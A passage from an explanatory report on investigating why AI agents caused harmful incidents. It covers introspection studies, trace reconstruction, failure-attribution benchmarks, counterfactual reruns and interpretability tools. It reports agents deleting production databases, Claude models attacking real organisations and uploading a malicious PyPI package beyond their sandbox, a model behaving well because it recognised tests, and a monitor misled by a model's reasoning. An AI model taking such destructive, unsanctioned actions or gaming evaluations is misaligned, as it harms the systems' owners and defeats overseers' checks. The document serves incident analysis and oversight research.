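Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, succeeded about 20% of the time when Lindsey injected the pattern at the most effective place and strength. It almost never reported an injection when there was none. In successful cases, it could report the injection before the concept had influenced its visible text, so it wasn't just reading its own words. This is evidence that the model has some access to its internal states, but failing about 80% of the time under favourable conditions would make its account unreliable.

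Another of Lindsey's tests is closer to the reviewer's question. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also injected the pattern for "bread" into its processing of the earlier text, it more often accepted the word as its own and gave a reason. The model was apparently checking the word against its earlier internal activity, not just rereading the transcript. But the reason it gave was false, because Lindsey had chosen the word.

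Work on open-weight models in 2026 found similar limits. *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection* (Lederman and Mahowald) found that models could detect that something unusual had happened but couldn't reliably identify it, and often guessed common, concrete words such as "apple". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar and colleagues) found that models detected injections much more often when the researchers suppressed the internal directions associated with refusing requests. Ordinary questioning may therefore underestimate what a model can detect, but an operations team that buys access to a model can't make that adjustment.

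Plunkett, Morris and colleagues report more encouraging evidence in *Self-Interpretability* (2025). They trained two OpenAI models to make choices, for instance between apartments, using randomly set weights for features such as natural light. The training examples never stated the weights, but the models could later report them with moderate accuracy, and practice at reporting made them more accurate. An agent might similarly be able to report that it generally favours deleting older volumes. But the experiment tested lasting preferences across many choices, so such a report would not establish whether age decided this deletion.

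### People invent reasons too

One might object that this holds agents to a higher standard than engineers. Nisbett and Wilson made the classic case against trusting people's explanations of their own behaviour in their 1977 paper *Telling More Than We Can Know*. They laid out four identical pairs of stockings and asked shoppers which was best. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by judging what would plausibly have caused it, which an onlooker could do equally well.

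The shop's agent may have cited the volume's age in the same way. The comparison supports treating both accounts as evidence to check. An invented reason also needn't be a lie, since the shoppers presumably believed theirs.

An engineer's account after the event and an agent's are not equally good. Ericsson and Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people can report fairly well on what they were attending to, especially if they speak while they work or soon afterwards. An engineer who spent ten minutes comparing two volumes will probably remember some of it. An agent whose reasoning is no longer in its context has no comparable memory to consult, unless saved notes preserve some of that reasoning.

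An investigator can also question an engineer over several weeks, compare the answers and ask colleagues whether the story fits. The engineer remembers the earlier interviews and has a job and a reputation to protect, which is a reason both to avoid being caught in a lie and to hide fault. An agent loses nothing by confessing or contradicting itself, so its readiness to accept blame adds very little credibility to its account, though it might add some to a person's. One advantage of questioning an agent is that a team can put the same question to a hundred copies, none of which has seen the others' answers.

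### Which claims the record can check

An agent's account usually mixes statements about events with statements about motives. The reviewer should separate the two, because a correct list of commands can make the stated motive seem better supported than it is. The four incidents include claims about events, instructions and omissions, which people can check if the records exist.

| Claim in the agent's account | What to check it against |
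|---|---|
| Replit: nobody could restore the database | An attempt to restore it, or the host's backups |
| PocketOS: the instructions forbade destructive Git commands | The system prompt and project rules in force at the time |
| PocketOS: the user never asked for a deletion | The full conversation |
| PocketOS: the agent didn't read the host's documentation | A complete trace of the pages and files it opened |
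| Opus 5: it had destroyed the database | The database itself and the command's output |
| 48,000 files: it had broken something | The script's log and the files that remained |

The claim about documentation is the hardest of these to confirm, because a missing log entry may mean only that nobody recorded the step. The claim also covers only what the agent opened during the run, and the model could have learned about Railway's volumes in training.

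The record isn't enough to confirm that Replit's agent panicked, or that the PocketOS agent believed its deletion would stay within staging. If the PocketOS agent stated that belief in written reasoning before the deletion, it at least didn't invent the belief afterwards. Its statement that it should have asked first is a judgement about good practice, which can be right even if the agent never considered asking. Claims about motive are most useful as suggestions of what to test. If the agent did assume that the deletion would stay within staging, a plain statement in its context that the volume also served production should have made the deletion less likely.

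## Rebuilding an explanation from the recorded run

The shop's reviewer can also set aside the agent's own account and build an explanation from the execution trace. An engineer or another program can write this reconstruction, and the team can require every statement to cite a trace entry. A reconstruction is trace-faithful if it matches the recorded run, whether or not it matches what drove the model.

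### From a trace to a report

Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, set out a method for turning a long trace into a structured report, and the report into a short narrative that a non-engineer can read. It has six stages:

1. Software converts the trace into a standard sequence of steps. Each step has an action and its observations, which can be a user query, tool input, tool output, reflection, error or final response.
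2. A language model splits the user's goal into requirements, each small enough to check separately.
3. At each step, a language model proposes which requirements the agent treated as met and what in the trace supports them. Every proposal must include a pointer to the relevant entry.
4. Ordinary code checks the pointers and discards any that lead nowhere or to the wrong type of entry. An optional extra check tests whether the cited text really implies the requirement.
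5. Code compares the agent's behaviour with the evidence and assigns a label to each requirement.
6. A language model writes the narrative from the report, under instructions to add nothing.

The label depends on three values, each 1 or 0. The first, β, is 1 if the agent's next action shows that it treated the requirement as settled. Internal evidence is 1 if something the agent produced, such as a reflection or the text of a tool call, supports the requirement. External evidence is 1 if something from the agent's surroundings, such as a tool's output, supports it.

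| β | Internal evidence | External evidence | Label | Behaviour and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Fully Grounded | Agree |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Self Grounded | Agree |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Externally Grounded | Agree |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Genuine Gap | Agree |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Ungrounded | Disagree |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Missed Internal Evidence | Disagree |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Missed External Evidence | Disagree |
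| 0 | 1 | 1 | Missed Recognition | Disagree |

### The method applied to the shop

One requirement is that the target volume belongs to staging. In the shop's trace, the agent listed the volumes, found a credential and deleted `orders-db`. The agent treated the requirement as met when it deleted the volume, so β is 1. The list didn't show which environment each volume belonged to, so external evidence is 0. The label then depends on what the agent wrote before the deletion.

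Suppose the agent wrote "`orders-db` is an old staging copy". A pointer to that sentence would pass every check, because the sentence is in the trace, the agent produced it, and it implies the requirement. Internal evidence is therefore 1 and the label is Self Grounded, which Vineis and colleagues count as agreement. If the agent instead wrote only that `orders-db` was the older volume and that the runbook allowed the removal of old volumes, neither statement would imply that the volume belongs to staging. With the extra check switched on, internal evidence would then be 0 and the label would be Ungrounded, which counts as a mismatch.

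The agent deleted the same volume in both cases and never checked which environment the volume belonged to. It got the better label by asserting something false, because the method tests whether the record supports the agent's behaviour and counts the agent's own words as support. That makes sense for some requirements, since an agent answering a question can reasonably rely on its own arithmetic. But whether a volume belongs to staging is a fact about the shop's systems, and the agent's claim can't establish it. An operations team using this method would do well to treat Self Grounded as a warning whenever a requirement concerns the state of a live system.

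The label also depends on the model provider's settings. If the provider withholds the agent's reasoning, the false assertion does not appear in the trace and the requirement is labeled Ungrounded. If the team turns on reasoning summaries, the same run could be labeled Self Grounded, even though the agent did no more checking.

The scheme also has no value for evidence against a requirement. If the list had marked `orders-db` as production, external evidence would still be 0, just as if the list had given no environment. An agent that called the volume a staging copy would still get the label Self Grounded. The structured report would include the list, so a careful reader could spot the contradiction, but the label wouldn't show it.

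All this assumes that the report includes the staging requirement. The engineer asked the agent to free disk space on staging, and a model might turn that into the single requirement "staging has more free space". We know to ask about the target's environment because we know how the run ended. Vineis and colleagues allow for adding requirements during a run, but in their experiments they wrote the whole list at the start, based on the user's goal.

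With the right requirement in place, the narrative might read: "The agent deleted `orders-db`, treating it as a staging volume. No tool output confirmed this." The reviewer would learn which check was missing far faster than by reading the trace. The narrative would be trace-faithful even if the model had actually picked the volume because it came first in the list.

### How well the method worked

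Vineis and colleagues tested their method on 548 traces of agents answering questions. They built two of the agents themselves. The ReAct agent alternates between reasoning and using tools, while the plan-and-act agent makes a plan, acts and then reflects. Each answered 116 questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose questions call for research and tool use, and 100 from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. The other 116 traces came from TRAIL, a public collection of agent traces. The method and the simpler alternatives it was compared with all used a small Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, for all their language-model work.

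A person built a structured report by hand for 32 of the traces. The fidelity score is the share of requirements in that report, across all steps, that the automatic report reproduced correctly. A wrong value or a wrong pointer made the whole entry an error. The alternative was to have the model fill in the same report from the same trace using a single prompt.

| Source of the traces | Full method | Single prompt |
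|---|---|---|
| ReAct agent | 0.904 | 0.075 |
| Plan-and-act agent | 0.842 | 0.057 |
| TRAIL | 0.644 | 0.046 |

Strict scoring probably exaggerates the gap, since 74% of the single-prompt reports scored zero. Even so, the same model did far better when it worked in small pieces and code checked its pointers. The TRAIL score is perhaps the best guide for a team that buys its agents, because only its traces came from somebody else's agent. Those traces mostly contain the agent's reasoning and don't show explicit calls to outside tools. But only eight of them had a human reference, and their scores varied widely.

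The researchers also compared three kinds of narrative. One came from the full method, another from the same narrator working with the single-prompt report, and the last from a model that read the raw trace and explained it directly. The direct approach never produced a narrative for 18.1% of the traces, even after 20 attempts. Some of those traces were too long for the free Gemini plan the researchers used, so a larger limit would probably have reduced the failures. Human ratings of the narratives that did appear were as follows:

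| Share of narratives that people rated | Full method | Single-prompt report | Direct from the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least partly faithful to the trace | 100% | 87% | 48% |
| Complete in essentials | 94% | 48% | 70% |
| Clear and well organised | 94% | 87% | 57% |
| Good overall | 97% | 55% | 22% |

The last column covers 23 narratives. The share rated good overall was 31% in a larger set of 26. People judged most of the direct narratives complete but about half of them unfaithful to the trace. A reader without the trace would have trouble telling which ones were unfaithful.

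An automated judge had the same trouble, rating 83% of the direct narratives good overall, while people accepted 22%. It did much better when it could compare each narrative with the full method's structured report, catching 14 of the 16 narratives that people had judged unfaithful. The structured report may therefore be more useful to a team than the narrative, because a person or a program can check other explanations against it.

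These results don't show how the method would perform on an outage. Vineis and colleagues chose question answering partly because its goals are well defined, so it is easier to judge whether an agent has met them, but operations work often depends on unwritten requirements, such as not changing production systems. The scores measure agreement with the trace, and nobody tested whether the reports identified what caused the model to act as it did.

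### Checking the trace against the system

A reconstruction can describe the trace accurately and still miss a false statement in it. The shop's trace ends with the agent's report that staging is clear, and no later tool output contradicts this, so someone has to look at the disk to check whether the report is true.

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier called Sauron that reads both the trace and the final state of the systems the agent worked on. One model proposes claims, such as "the saved report gives a total of $1,147", and a separate check compares each claim with its source before the claim can support a verdict. The researchers planted faults in simulated personal-assistant runs and paired each faulty run with a clean one. Sauron detected 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean runs. Two rival verifiers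 also received the full trace, but when the agent's claims conflicted with the final state, they flagged clean runs more often than faulty ones.

To check its agent's report in this way, the shop would need a snapshot of its storage from just after the run, before anyone began repairs. It would also need clearly worded criteria. In a separate test, Sauron's verdicts differed from those of human reviewers on 65 of 2,586 criteria, and all but three of these differences were over how to interpret the criterion rather than over the evidence.

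### Finding the step that went wrong

Failure attribution is a narrower kind of reconstruction, an attempt to identify which step or component caused a run to fail. Much of the current research began with two benchmarks from 2025.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a set of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The paper defines a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. If a run has several, the earliest is chosen. In the shop, the command to delete `orders-db` is a decisive error, because replacing it with one to delete `orders-db-stg` would have saved the orders.

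The definition describes an experiment, but three experts assigned the labels by reading the logs. They spent about 84 hours on this and were unsure about 15–30% of their initial labels, which they settled by discussion. The best automated method at the time correctly identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the exact step in 14.2%.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can give a more detailed diagnosis. It contains 148 traces in the OpenTelemetry format, in which people marked 841 errors and sorted them into categories, such as choosing the wrong tool or misreading its output. On the joint measure, a model scores only when it gets both the location and the category of an error right. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model tested, scored 18% on the GAIA traces and 5% on traces from SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs in real software.

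Scores have since risen. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on Who&When in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. Sanayei and colleagues ran Sauron on TRAIL. Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) also used TRAIL, to test a framework from their company, Deepchecks, in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*. The table gives the highest scores in these three papers.

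| Benchmark | Score | Method | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, runs averaging 9 steps | 52.4% | GPT-5.6 Terra | Failures with the exact step named |
| Who&When, runs averaging 29 steps | 39.3% | Claude Opus 4.8 | Failures with the exact step named |
| TRAIL, GAIA traces | 44% | Sauron with GPT-5.6 Sol | Marked errors found, with place and category right |
| TRAIL, SWE-bench traces | 10% | Sauron with GPT-5.6 Sol | Marked errors found, with place and category right |
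| TRAIL, GAIA traces | 61.6% | Deepchecks with GPT-5.4 | Reported errors that match a marked one |
| TRAIL, SWE-bench traces | 63.8% | Deepchecks with GPT-5.4 | Reported errors that match a marked one |

Sauron's 10% and Deepchecks's 63.8% measure different things, so they don't conflict. A tool that correctly reported one error per trace would score 100% by the Deepchecks measure, yet miss most of the five or six errors in a typical trace. The Who&When scores also appear to come from small samples, perhaps 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so a few lucky answers could change them noticeably.

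Breaking up the trace also helps a model locate errors. When GPT-5.4 read each GAIA trace whole, 29% of the errors it reported were in the right place. When it ran inside the Deepchecks framework, which examines each span separately, 82% were.

Long software tasks remain difficult. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports results for five models from the first half of the year, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They averaged only 40–44% across seven sets of tasks, even when an answer up to three steps early counted as correct. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of demanding programming tasks, they scored 13–23%. An on-call engineer who followed a model's first answer would usually start in the wrong place.

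A model's internal numbers may contain information about a failure that its answers leave out. Zheng, Wu and colleagues trained simple classifiers on these numbers from small open-weight models. With one model, the classifier found the failing step in 48% of the short runs, compared with 14% for the best prompt. But because the training used the benchmark's own labels, the classifiers may partly have learned where mistakes tend to occur in this kind of run.

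### What the benchmarks count as correct

Human labels can be inconsistent. Madvil and colleagues found a TRAIL trace in which an agent made the same malformed tool call several times. The annotators sometimes marked the error on the model call that wrote the request and sometimes on the tool call that received it. An engineer would need to know which they meant, because the first suggests changing the prompt and the second suggests changing the tool.

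Researchers can avoid such disputes by planting the error themselves. Who&When Pro, a successor to the original benchmark, contains 12,326 failed runs. Its creators, according to *ReCast* (2026), put one error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. They therefore know which step caused each failure.

A planted error can leave signs that it was planted. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) describes a classifier that read the reasoning for one step at a time, with no view of the rest of the run. It still found the faulty step in 95–100% of runs from two of the agent systems. In one of those systems, planting the error left no reasoning after the faulty step, so choosing the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. A high score on such runs is weak evidence of how well a tool would handle an agent's own mistakes.

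Omissions are hard to trace to an exact step. *VERSE* (2026) tested an automated reviewer on 1,354 runs with a planted fault. The reviewer's first choice for the type of fault was right 62% of the time, and it named the exact step 37% of the time. When the fault was a crucial edit removed from the run, it named the exact step in only 4% of cases but came within one step in 88%. The shop's agent also omitted a step. It never checked the volume's environment, though it could reasonably have done so at several points before the deletion.

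### Why the step is not the reason

Suppose an attribution tool correctly named the model call that requested the deletion. The shop's reviewer could have learned this from the storage log. Correcting that call would have saved the database whatever had caused the call, so naming it doesn't help the reviewer tell whether the volume's age, its place in the list or the wording of the runbook led the model to make it. Knowing the call does show where a safeguard, such as required approval for the command, could have stopped the deletion.

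The trouble may also have started earlier. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the decisive step from the origin, which is the earliest point where the run left a sound state in a way that led to the failure. In a study of 95 failed runs, the origin was a decision in only 40. The shop's run arguably went wrong when the tool returned two volume names without their environments, before the agent had made any mistake.

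Some failures begin before a run, so their origin has no step number. The survey of agent operations by Wang, Pei and colleagues includes failures that begin in an unclear task or a bad configuration. The runbook's wording, the missing labels and the credential's broad permissions all existed before the engineer typed the request. A tool that has to choose a step will attribute the failure to something the agent did, even if the team could prevent a repeat only by changing what it gave the agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that an agent is sometimes the wrong unit to blame.

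A reviewer who suspects that the runbook led the agent to act as it did can't confirm this from the trace alone. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that such a claim must be tested by rerunning the agent from a saved state with the suspected cause changed.

### How hindsight distorts a reconstruction

Anyone who reconstructs the shop's incident knows that `orders-db` was production, so the missing `-stg` suffix looks like an obvious warning. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was after learning it. A reviewer may then conclude that the agent ignored a warning, when the list it read contained two similar names and no labels.

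The experts who labelled Who&When were exposed to this bias because they knew that every run had failed. They were asked to find the mistake responsible, not to consider whether a run had been reasonable but unlucky. Nobody asked other experts to judge the same steps without knowing the outcome, so we can't tell how much the bias affected the labels.

There is some indirect evidence for automated reviewers. Zhang and colleagues tested their methods with and without the correct answer to the agents' question. On the shorter runs, a GPT-4o reviewer that went through the log step by step found the decisive error 25.5% of the time with the answer and 15.3% without it. In two of the six comparisons, however, the reviewer named the right step slightly less often when it had the answer. Still, a reviewer that knows the answer can recognise a wrong turn that the agent had no way to recognise. This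 makes it better at locating the error but a poorer guide to what the agent should have noticed. *BLADE* (2026) tests attribution without the answer, which is closer to the agent's position.

Reviewing only failed runs can also distort an explanation. *MASIF* (2026) studies errors in both successful and failed runs, and points out that attribution research mostly looks for steps that explain a failure. Suppose the shop's agent never checks a volume's environment, and deletes the right volume 50 times before a run goes wrong. The missing check is a serious weakness, but it doesn't by itself explain the 51st run, because the first 50 skipped it too. A reviewer who reads only the failed run can't see that. The reviewer would also miss a run in which the agent misread a date but happened to delete the right volume.

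The shop could reduce both distortions with little effort. It could cut the failed trace off just before the deletion, mix it with traces of successful clean-ups cut off at the same point, and ask an engineer who doesn't know the outcomes which runs should stop for a check. If the engineer flags the failed run and few of the others, the trace contained a warning that a careful agent could have noticed. If the engineer flags all of them, the agent's usual procedure is unsafe. If the engineer flags none, the agent probably lacked information that somebody should have given it, such as a label on the production volume.

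## Testing a proposed reason by reruns and by looking inside the model

The shop's reviewer now has several possible reasons why the agent deleted `orders-db`, including the missing labels, the volume's age and its place in the list. The recorded run fits all of them. To find out which ones mattered, the reviewer has to change them one at a time and see whether the agent acts differently.

### How a counterfactual rerun works

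A counterfactual rerun does this from a saved point. For the shop, the procedure would be:

1. Save what the agent had just before it listed the volumes, including its context, the model version and settings, the tool definitions and the harness version.
2. Copy the storage system into a sandbox, an isolated environment where a deletion harms nobody.
3. Restart the agent many times with nothing changed, and count how often it deletes `orders-db`.
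4. Change one factor, for example by adding a label that marks `orders-db` as production.
5. Restart the agent as many times again, and compare the two counts.

The unchanged reruns are essential because the model's output varies by chance. The effect of the factor is the difference between two probabilities:

effect = P(action | original) − P(action | factor changed)

Suppose the agent deletes `orders-db` in 14 of 20 unchanged reruns and in 3 of 20 after the label is added. The estimated effect is 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.55. Its standard error is the square root of (0.70 × 0.30 / 20) + (0.15 × 0.85 / 20), or about 0.13. A rough 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, is 0.30 to 0.80. Even the low end is a large effect, so the missing label was a deciding factor.

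This finding is about the agent's tendency in that situation. To apply it to the original run, suppose each unchanged rerun has a twin that differs only in the label. If the estimated rates are right, at most 3 of the 14 deletions would also happen in the labelled twin, so the label would prevent at least 11 of them, or 79%. The label would probably have prevented the original deletion too, but it might not have.

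The reruns also don't show how the agent interpreted the missing label. It may have thought `orders-db` was in staging, or it may consider whether a database is in staging only when there is a label. The 0.55 also doesn't measure the label's share of responsibility for the deletions. A single choice can depend on several things at once, so reordering the list might reduce deletions just as much.

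### Causes that hide each other

Changing one factor at a time would miss both causes in the earlier variation on the shop's story, where the runbook's line and a note calling `orders-db` obsolete were each enough to prompt the deletion. The reruns might come out like this (the numbers are again invented):

| Runbook line | Note | Deletions in 20 reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 14 |
| Removed | Present | 13 |
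| Present | Removed | 14 |
| Removed | Removed | 2 |

Removing the line alone changes the rate by 0.05, and removing the note alone doesn't change it, but removing both changes it by 0.60. A reviewer who only tested each removal separately would wrongly rule out both texts as reasons.

Testing every combination of factors quickly requires a lot of reruns. Four factors, each present or absent, make 16 combinations, or 320 reruns at 20 each. Starting by removing all the suspected factors together takes fewer. If the agent still deletes the volume as often, the cause is probably something else. If the deletions mostly stop, the reviewer can restore the factors one at a time to see which are enough on their own to cause deletions. This could still miss factors that work only in combination, such as a vague runbook that does harm only when labels are missing, so the reviewer may have to restore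 some in pairs.

### Vague instructions as a cause

Experiments on other agents can suggest which factor to test first. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the wording of instructions while keeping the environment and the correct action fixed. They wrote 69 families of operations tasks, such as deleting stale branches or rolling back a staging release, and based each on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or the behaviour of a real tool. Each family has 32 versions of the instruction, combining four levels of clarity about the intended action, four levels of precision about its target and two levels of potential damage. The full set has 2,208 prompts.

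Five combinations of model and harness ran the prompts with approval switched off. A program then compared each system before and after the run to check whether the agent had done what was intended, changed the wrong object or gone further than the task required.

The target's description mattered most. In runs where the agent acted, it acted on a wrong target 9.6% of the time when the instruction named the target exactly, and 75.1% of the time when the description was vaguest, such as "the old one". These percentages leave out runs where the agent asked a question or stopped, which happened more often when the target was vague. Over all runs, the share with a wrong target rose from roughly 7% to 45%. The paper's headline figure, that 55.8–67.8% of runs overstepped a boundary, also leaves out runs where the agent asked or stopped. Counting every scored run, the range is 27.0–46.3%.

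The potential damage hardly affected whether agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the instruction placed the work on a contained system and in 64.0% when the system was shared or in production. The harness made more difference. One OpenAI model asked the user for clarification in 31.8% of runs under OpenAI's own harness, Codex, but in 10.5% under another, OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier, though they didn't test this.

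The phrase "old volumes" in the shop's runbook closely resembles the vaguest targets in these tasks, so the reviewer has good reason to test that wording early. But the models, which included Claude Haiku 4.5, were not the strongest available, and an average over 69 kinds of task can't show what caused a particular deletion.

### Rerunning real incidents

During hacking exercises, Claude models attacked real organisations' systems. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In July 2026, Anthropic said the models appeared to have attacked because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. In September, it published the results of rerunning some of these incidents. After the reruns and other work, it conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written.

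The investigators cut a transcript at a chosen point, edited the evidence the model saw, and let it continue many times. Another model judged whether the first model still took the harmful action. In one case similar to the shop's, Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company's system, found a real company with almost the same name, and attacked that company instead.

| What the investigators added | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 engaged the real system |
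|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 67% |
| A banner on the system saying that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A note to the model prohibiting access | 0% |

The registration record had an effect of 0.02 by the formula above, and the banner had an effect of 0.46. Opus 4.7 had already written that the site was real, so further evidence of this added little. Signs that the model lacked permission had a much larger effect, but it questioned ownership or permission in its written reasoning in only 1.5% of reruns. A reviewer who relied on that reasoning would probably have missed this effect.

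The opposite happened with Claude Mythos 5, which wrote a great deal about a factor that had much less influence than it seemed to. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, while insisting that its environment was simulated. The investigators added evidence that the environment was real at the point where the model committed to the plan. The share of reruns in which it wrote that the environment was or might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still took actions outside its sandbox about 45% of the time, as before. Only a blunt statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, and in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to do it. When the shop tests its label, it should therefore count deletions rather than mentions of production.

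The position of the edit also affects the result. The investigators reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope. When the reminder came last in the context, the model stopped in 90% of reruns, but when three of its own turns followed the reminder, it stopped in 40%. A label that the shop's agent reads immediately before the delete command could therefore look more protective than it would be if the agent read it much earlier.

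In one run, a third model, an internal research model, broke into outside systems, then stopped when it recognised a real company's name. When the investigators reran that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It never stopped when they replaced the name with a fictitious one. The real name was therefore a deciding factor in the original decision to stop, but it would be wrong to conclude from that one run that the model usually stops when it recognises a real company.

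The investigators also wrote the opening of this model's reasoning for it. The model stopped every time when they wrote that the company was real, and never when they wrote that the internet was simulated. It stopped 14% of the time with a neutral opening and 5.5% of the time with nothing added, so part of an edit's effect may come from interrupting the model. The shop could control for this by comparing its production label with an uninformative one, such as the name of the data centre.

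A simpler test is to check whether the model could have understood the evidence at all. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident separately. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems, but during the incident the model clearly reasoned that the systems were real for only about 1% of actions. The model could evidently recognize real systems but mostly didn't during the task. The shop could show a fresh copy of its agent the list of two volumes and ask which one is production. If the copy can't tell, the list needs a label showing which one it is.

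Anthropic says it trusts reruns less than written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions, because researchers have less experience interpreting reruns. This ranking is odd, since the company's first explanation relied on written reasoning and didn't hold up. Its caution about reruns is still fair, because the results depend on where investigators cut the transcript and how they word the edit. However, Anthropic is most confident in comparisons between conditions, and a counterfactual rerun is one such comparison.

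### What can prevent a rerun

Chance makes small tests unreliable. The reviewer would need about 130 reruns of each kind to narrow the shop's interval to 0.10 either side. Rare behaviour is even harder to test. If a model stops 5.5% of the time, there is about a one-in-three chance that it won't stop in any of 20 reruns. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs of one exercise, so a single rerun would probably have shown none. If the shop's agent deletes the wrong volume once in 200 runs, the reviewer may have to restart it from later in the run, where the deletion is more likely, even though its earlier choices will then be fixed.

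The model may also be unavailable, as the main model from the Hugging Face attack was by the time METR investigated. A successor is a poor substitute because it may act differently in the same situation. When Anthropic restarted different models from the moment Opus 4.7 found the real company, Opus 4.7 held back in about 17% of reruns, Opus 5 in almost half and Mythos 5.1 in about 82%. Rerunning the shop's incident on a newer model would show whether that model is safer, but not why the old one deleted the volume.

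Encrypted reasoning poses a different obstacle because a customer can't edit it. If it contains the agent's sentence about age, the shop can't remove the sentence and let the agent continue. Adding a label could also make the context contradictory, because the hidden text may already state that neither volume has one. It is safest to restart from before the agent wrote that reasoning.

Copying the environment can be a large job. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tests incident repair and gives every run a fresh cluster on a cloud machine, with databases, queues and simulated traffic. One of its three applications has 45 services. A shop could copy its own storage this way but not its payment company's systems. It could replay that company's recorded replies, but it would have none for a request that the agent didn't send the first time. Anthropic had a Claude model generate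 the replies of outside systems, and it warns that the agent may behave differently as a result.

How many tokens a rerun uses depends on where it starts. Runs in *Incident-Arena* averaged 68 steps and 4.0 million tokens. At that length, the shop's 40 reruns would use 160 million tokens, and a test of all 16 combinations of four factors would use nearly 1.3 billion. The shop's run was short, so its reruns would use far fewer tokens.

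A sandbox can also look like a test to the model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests. It had become better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. An agent that spares `orders-db` in a sandbox might similarly be responding to the sandbox.

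### What researchers can see inside a model

Reruns only reveal how a model's outputs change with its inputs, so they can show that a label matters but not whether the agent represented `orders-db` as staging when it issued the command. Interpretability researchers try to answer such questions by studying a model's activations, which Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes as the long lists of numbers a model computes between taking in words and producing them.

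The simplest tool is a probe, the kind of classifier that Li and colleagues used. For the shop, researchers would train a probe on activations from text about systems known to be staging or production, then apply it at the point where the agent read `orders-db`. If the probe classified the activations as "staging", they probably contained that information, but the agent may not have used it.

An activation intervention tests whether the model uses the information. Researchers change some of the model's internal numbers while it runs and see whether its behaviour changes. This is a counterfactual rerun with the changed factor inside the model, and the same formula applies. The ablation by Li and colleagues, which changed some of a model's security verdicts, was one such test. Nanda and colleagues report that when researchers subtracted a pattern associated with recognising tests from Sonnet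 4.5's internal numbers, its measured rate of misalignment rose from 0% to about 8%. Recognising the test had therefore accounted for at least some of the model's good behaviour.

For the shop, researchers could add a pattern associated with production systems to the model's internal activity when the agent reads `orders-db`, without changing the visible text. Fewer deletions would suggest that the agent's choice depended on how it represented the volume's environment. They would also have to check whether the agent still deleted `orders-db-stg` when it should, because the pattern might just make the model cautious about deleting anything.

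*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer kind of tool, which translates activations into sentences. The tool consists of two trained copies of the model under study. One learns to turn activations into a text description, and the other learns to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, so the description has to carry information about the activations. It doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, although they became more informative as training went on. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool found cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this.

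Anthropic used the same tool on the PyPI incident. Mythos 5 explicitly referred to its environment as simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of them the translation indicated that something was real. At one point the model wrote about a simulated payment page while the translation described a real one. The company calls this evidence weak because the tool can make things up. Some translations may also only describe the text the model was writing. For example, one described the model as "building a justification for continuing" when it was writing an argument that its actions were harmless. A reviewer can treat such translations much like the agent's own account, as suggestions to test.

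### Who can use these tools

Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has found complete accounts of a model's mechanisms difficult to produce, and now favours safety work likely to help within 18 months. The team has had more success translating activations into text. Anthropic already runs monitors built on such tools in production, though they aren't yet reliable enough to be the primary defence. Nanda and colleagues announced a similar change of direction at Google DeepMind in 2025.

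A practical reason to keep trying is that text-based monitors have less to read when a model can solve problems without writing out its reasoning, and Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. The text can also mislead a monitor. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the PyPI incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half.

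A team can read or change a model's activations only if it runs the model on computers it controls, which it can do with an open-weight agent. Some of the tools are free. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released trained translators for popular open models. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, released code for a method that picks out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation, with an online demonstration on an open-weight Qwen model.

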